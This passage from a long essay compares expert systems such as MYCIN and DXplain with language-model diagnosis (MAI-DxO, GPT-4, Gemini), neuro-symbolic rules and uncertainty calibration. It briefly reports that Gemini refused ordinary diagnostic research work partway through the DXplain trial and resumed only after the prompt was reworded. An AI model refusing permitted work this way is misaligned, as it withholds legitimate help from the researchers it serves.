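Davis proposed an evaluation that could have separated the explanations. It would collect many everyday inferences and check whether Cyc has the knowledge needed for each one it gets wrong. If the knowledge is missing and somebody can add it without spoiling other answers, the failure supports Lenat. If the knowledge is present but Cyc takes too long to find it, or chooses an invalid answer instead, the failure looks more like the relevance problem Dreyfus described. An outsider would need months of help from Cyc's staff to do this, and in 2017 the company withdrew even OpenCyc, the part of the knowledge base it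 had given away.

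## What learned models supply and what they leave uncertain

Lenat's staff wrote common sense down by hand. A large language model picks up much of the same knowledge from text that people wrote for other reasons. In training, a program predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of documents. It adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions, and nobody lists the objects, attributes or rules in advance.

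A mechanic can therefore tell a language model that the engine turns over, the tank is half full and the pump hums, but no petrol reaches the engine. The garage's rules have no terms for the last two facts, but a model trained on repair manuals can use them to suggest a blocked fuel line. A language model allows a richer description of the car, whereas a new calculus changes only how a program scores a description. But if the mechanic types only the three facts that the garage's program asks for, the model cannot distinguish a blocked fuel line from a dead ignition coil, and its diagnosis is a guess unless it prompts the mechanic for more facts.

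The disadvantage is that nobody can check a language model rule by rule. A physician could read MYCIN's streptococcus rule, object to the 0.7 and change it. A parameter in a language model has no such fixed meaning, because it may affect answers about infections, cookery and law. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes language models as reliably passing on information that other people have already justified, without supplying any justification of their own. They can generate an explanation on request, but it may not reflect how they produced the answer, whereas MYCIN printed the rules it had used.

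### DXplain against two chatbots

DXplain is a diagnostic expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 clinical findings. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), its developers, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, compared it with two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5, on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as they could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the cases were probably not in the models' training data.

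The language models received the text of each case, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Three physicians therefore marked the findings in each case, and two of the researchers kept those that at least two physicians had marked and matched them to DXplain's terms. Each system then produced a ranked list of diagnoses, and the researchers counted the first 25.

| System | Correct diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | Correct diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | Correct diagnosis in the top five, with laboratory results |
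| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DXplain | 20 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 8 of 36 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The trial tested the language models in March 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that an expert system with enough knowledge and careful users could match a general chatbot at diagnosis.

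The systems also missed different cases. DXplain failed to list the correct diagnosis in nine of the 36 cases, no matter how the researchers entered the findings, but at least one of the language models listed it in six of those nine. Together, the three systems listed the correct diagnosis in 33 cases.

DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, so the trial didn't test how it handles a disease its builders left out. It made one mistake because its profile of a blood disorder lacked a laboratory finding that the patient had. In another case, the patient had a tear in the aorta and three weeks of chest pain, and DXplain counted the long duration too heavily against the diagnosis. A better weight for duration would have helped in the second case but not the first.

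Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which a language model translates case notes into DXplain's vocabulary. This would save the physicians time and keep DXplain's ability to show which findings support each diagnosis. Findings that DXplain has no term for would still be lost.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five members of a medical panel. One member lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates them after each finding, roughly following Bayes' rule. The others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for consistency. The panel can ask a question, order a test or give its final diagnosis. The language model estimates the probabilities during the case, whereas Pathfinder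 took them from an expert's tables.

The researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO's most accurate setting got 85.5 per cent of cases right, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20 per cent on the 56 most recent cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had worked without textbooks and other ordinary resources. A later version, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly addressed this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026),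 physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without, against 83 per cent for MAI-DxO. On more typical emergency cases, physicians scored 47 per cent and MAI-DxO 80 per cent. The gaps are large, but the physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals often send such difficult cases to specialists.

One case from the 2025 study shows that a language model can diagnose a cause nobody has written a rule for, which MYCIN could not do. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's model o3, working from a simple prompt, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. The MAI-DxO panel considered a poison within the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

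That case also bears on the dispute between Lenat and Dreyfus. MAI-DxO was running on o3 too, so the knowledge was probably available both times, but o3 failed to use it with the simple prompt. However, such corrections were not the main source of MAI-DxO's accuracy, since o3 was right in 78.6 per cent of cases with the simple prompt and the panel raised this to 81.9 per cent.

### How open the cases were

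The consultations were open-ended in that the panel could ask anything and name any disease. The researchers used consecutive published cases instead of choosing ones that suited the program. They held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished the design. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest, although most were published after the models' training data ended.

The test was otherwise closed. Every patient had a disease that medicine had already named, so no case was like a *Legionella* infection before the bacterium was discovered. The 2025 version included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

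The simulated patients were limited too. Physicians and models often asked about things that the case file didn't mention. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this revealed which questions were unlikely to lead to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent plausible findings that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found only eight that might be a problem, and none that gave away the diagnosis. This makes the test fairer, but the invented findings are unsurprising by design, whereas a real patient may mention something that no file would have suggested.

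A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to practice by using the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed physicians at several points between arrival and admission. At the first point, when staff knew least, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67 per cent of 76 cases, against 55 per cent for a physician. This is the best evidence here that such models cope with messy information, but hospital staff had already examined the patients and decided what to write down, as they had for MYCIN. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan a study in which patients talk to MAI-DxO directly.

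### Rule bases written by language models

Some researchers use language models to write expert systems rather than replace them. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) generate knowledge bases in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

1. The user names a topic and sets a breadth and a depth.
2. The program asks a language model for the concepts most closely related to the topic, up to the chosen breadth, and for the relations among them.
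3. It translates the answer into Prolog facts, using a fixed list of relations such as "causes" and "implies", and stores the model's explanation beside each relation.
4. It repeats the request for each new concept until it reaches the chosen depth. With a breadth of five and a depth of two, this takes at most 31 requests.
5. A human expert can then read the facts and correct them.

This procedure removes much of Feigenbaum's bottleneck. The researchers checked 250 facts and found that 99.2 per cent were correct. They calculate with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 90.6 per cent. If errors are independent, the ten facts behind a conclusion would all be correct 92 per cent of the time at the higher rate, but only 37 per cent of the time at the lower one.

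A check of this kind finds false facts but not missing ones. If a fault has seven common causes and the breadth is five, the program leaves out at least two, and a reader who sees five correct causes may not notice. A language model is much more likely than a single interviewer to include the fuel line, but the finished program, like the garage's original one, has a fixed vocabulary and answers only from what is in its file.

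### Rules that correct a model's predictions

In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the language model running and use rules to correct it. Their program, NeSyS, is a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, such as what a website will show when a shopper clicks "next page". The researchers first collect the language model's mistakes on practice questions and group similar ones together. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, then writes a short Python function to correct each group, and NeSyS keeps the function only if it improves accuracy on the practice questions. Finally, the researchers train the language model further, mostly on examples that the rules don't cover, and collect its remaining mistakes to write more rules.

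Combining the two requires an uncertainty calculus. The language model gives each candidate outcome a probability *p*. Each rule gives it a score, normally between −1 and 1, and *E* is the weighted sum of these scores. The adjusted score is

*p* × exp(*γE*), where *γ* = 1 + the largest gap between the candidates' log-probabilities.

Suppose the model gives one outcome 0.9 and another 0.1, and a rule with a weight of 1 scores the first at −1. The gap is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.2, so *γ* is 3.2. The first outcome's score falls to 0.9 × exp(−3.2) = 0.04, and the second wins. With *γ* fixed at 1, the first outcome would score 0.33 and win despite the rule. Varying *γ* lets a single rule at full strength overturn the model's choice, however sure the model was.

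The researchers tested this on simulated science tasks (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and crafting objects in a game (PlanCraft). For a small language model with about a billion parameters, the percentages of correct predictions were:

| Environment | Model trained on all the examples | Rules alone | Rules and model together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceWorld | 64.4 | 54.7 | 68.3 |
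| WebShop | 47.5 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| PlanCraft | 80.5 | 81.2 | 87.7 |

The combination used only 35 to 60 per cent of the training examples. The rules helped most where an environment follows exact procedures. On WebShop's search questions, the small model scored zero and the rules scored 100 per cent. Without rules, several larger models also scored zero, and only GPT-5-mini did well, answering 89 per cent correctly. Across all WebShop questions, however, GPT-5-mini scored 81 per cent and the small model with GPT-5-mini's rules scored 92. The rules benefited from the marked practice questions, but they also apply a general point the same way every time.

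Zhao and colleagues tried four formulas for combining the rules with the model, and the small model's average accuracy varied only between 81.4 and 82.7 per cent. Fixing *γ* at 1 cut that accuracy to 70.1 per cent. Similarly, in the experiments of the 1980s, the choice among sensible calculi often mattered less than the numbers people put into them.

Most of these tests were multiple choice, and the correct outcome was always among the options. In the one open-ended test, the rules modestly raised a shopping program's average reward, from 0.28 to 0.33 over 100 sessions. Each set of rules works only in the environment GPT-5-mini wrote it for, so the rules are as narrow as XCON's.

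### Can rules capture the valuable abilities?

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University would expect such rules to remain a minor addition. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of rules that people can read describes everything a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
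3. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are the ones that rules leave out. Cheng's reason, which goes beyond the familiar point about tacit knowledge, is that no number of if-then rules can capture quantities that depend on one another. The example is the butcher Cook Ding, who in an ancient Chinese story adjusts the angle of his wrist to the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the cut, each of which depends on the others.

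The third step is the weak point, because experience covers only the expert systems that people have built. XCON, one of the largest, had 6,200 rules, which doesn't show what a billion rules could do. Cheng could reply that nobody can read a billion rules, but that would make length the obstacle, and Cheng insists it is not. The step also fails in narrow fields, where DXplain did about as well as GPT-4 and a few Python functions beat a trained language model at predicting a shopping site.

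The coupling explanation doesn't fill the gap in the argument, because physicists routinely write short equations for quantities that depend on one another, and the fan controller's two fuzzy rules cover every combination of temperature and humidity. Even if every step held, the argument would show only that rules can't capture some abilities, not that they can't capture any of the valuable ones. Cheng's historical claim is stronger, since nobody has written a rule base that comes near a language model's range, though Cyc's staff tried for decades.

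### Confidence in familiar and unfamiliar cases

MYCIN told physicians when it didn't recognise the name of a bacterium they had typed. A language model can nearly always produce a fluent answer, so gaps in its knowledge may not be obvious. Garrido-Merchán and Puente describe a model whose training data ended before Pope Francis died in April 2025. Asked about him roughly two weeks after his death, it stated that he was alive as of 7 May. It therefore matters whether a model's confidence drops when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

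A language model computes a probability for each piece of text it might produce, and it can also state its confidence in words if the user asks. The computed probability applies to a particular wording, so the probability of a fact may be split among several wordings. If a model gives "heart attack" 0.5 and "myocardial infarction" 0.4, its probability for the disease is the sum, 0.9. The stated confidence is also predicted text, so its reliability depends on how the model was trained.

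Researchers commonly judge such numbers by calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated model can be just as confident on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. Suppose a program reports 90 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 patients. It correctly diagnoses 900 of the 950 patients with diseases it was trained on and misdiagnoses all 50 with a disease that is new to it. The program is perfectly calibrated on these patients, even though it is always wrong about the new disease. If the new disease spreads to 200 patients in 1,000, the program will be right about 76 per cent of the time while still reporting 90 per cent confidence.

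The NeSyS experiments give some evidence that a learned model can be confident in wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues fixed *γ* at 1, so that a rule could only moderately change the model's probabilities, the small model's accuracy on WebShop fell from 92 to 61 per cent. The model must often have given a wrong outcome a much higher probability than the right one, in an environment whose procedures it had not mastered. Larger models may do better, but the studies of medical diagnosis provide little evidence of this. Nori and colleagues scored MAI-DxO on accuracy and cost, which doesn't show whether the panel's probabilities were lower in the cases it got wrong.

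A model's written warning can also be unrelated to the case. Halfway through the DXplain trial, Gemini returned a message that it was only a language model and could not respond. It resumed answering when the researchers reworded the first sentence of the prompt.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. This works if the errors are independent. If each answer is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of nine independent answers is right 98 per cent of the time. But answers from one model come from the same source, so their errors are not independent. In the 2025 study, combining several separate panels raised MAI-DxO's accuracy only from 81.9 to 85.5 per cent, which suggests that the panels tended to fail on the same cases. When they do, they may agree on a wrong diagnosis, leaving no disagreement to signal doubt.

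### An "I don't know" that a program learns

Dempster-Shafer theory is more direct, because it lets a program leave some of its belief uncommitted. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) applies this to fuzzy rules learned from examples. The program divides each rule's belief among the possible answers and "I don't know", depending on how well the rule fits the case, then combines the results using Dempster's rule. In a simplified version, a rule that fits to degree 0.1 and supports its answer with a weight of 0.9 would put 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of its belief on that answer and leave 0.91 uncommitted.

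On 30 real data sets, the method classified new cases significantly better than the two usual ways of combining such rules. It also assigned more belief to "I don't know" where there were few training examples nearby. This is an improvement on MYCIN's scores, but the warning covers only the attributes on the program's list. The program treats a missing measurement as a perfect fit to every rule, so leaving out a reading doesn't by itself weaken any rule.

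Shiraishi and colleagues credit Murat Sensoy and his colleagues with bringing the theory into deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in 2018. In this method, known as evidential deep learning, the network produces an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each of *K* possible answers. If *S* is the total evidence plus *K*, then

belief in an answer = its evidence / *S*, and uncommitted belief = *K* / *S*.

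With three diseases and no evidence, the uncommitted belief is 1. With evidence of 27 for hepatitis and none for the others, *S* is 30, so hepatitis has a belief of 0.9 and 0.1 stays uncommitted. If each disease has evidence of 10, each gets a belief of 0.30 and only 0.09 stays uncommitted. An ordinary network would give each disease a probability of one third whether there was no evidence or evenly balanced evidence.

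Critics doubt that the network learns the right amount of evidence. The training data contain cases and their correct answers, but no correct value for *S*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty per example, and each penalty depends only on the network's output and the correct answer. Suppose one kind of patient appears 10 times in the data and another 10,000 times, and 90 per cent of each kind have hepatitis. A network flexible enough to treat the two kinds separately does best by giving both the same output, and therefore the same uncommitted belief. If the evidence were a count of past patients, the uncommitted belief would be 3/13, or 0.23, for the rare kind and 0.0003 for the common one.

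The method's defenders can answer that uncommitted belief doesn't have to be a count to be a useful alarm. In practice a network may not have learned much about rare patients, which would leave their uncommitted belief higher. This is a fair reply, but the number then depends on how long the network was trained and how the designers set the penalty. For a patient unlike any in the data, no example has trained the network to report little evidence, so the result depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Designers can add unfamiliar cases to the training data and penalise any evidence the network reports for them, but they have to choose those cases, much as the builder of a Bayesian program has to guess how "other" diseases behave. Even then, the network could still be expected to report plenty of evidence for the patient with an unlisted disease and only a cough.
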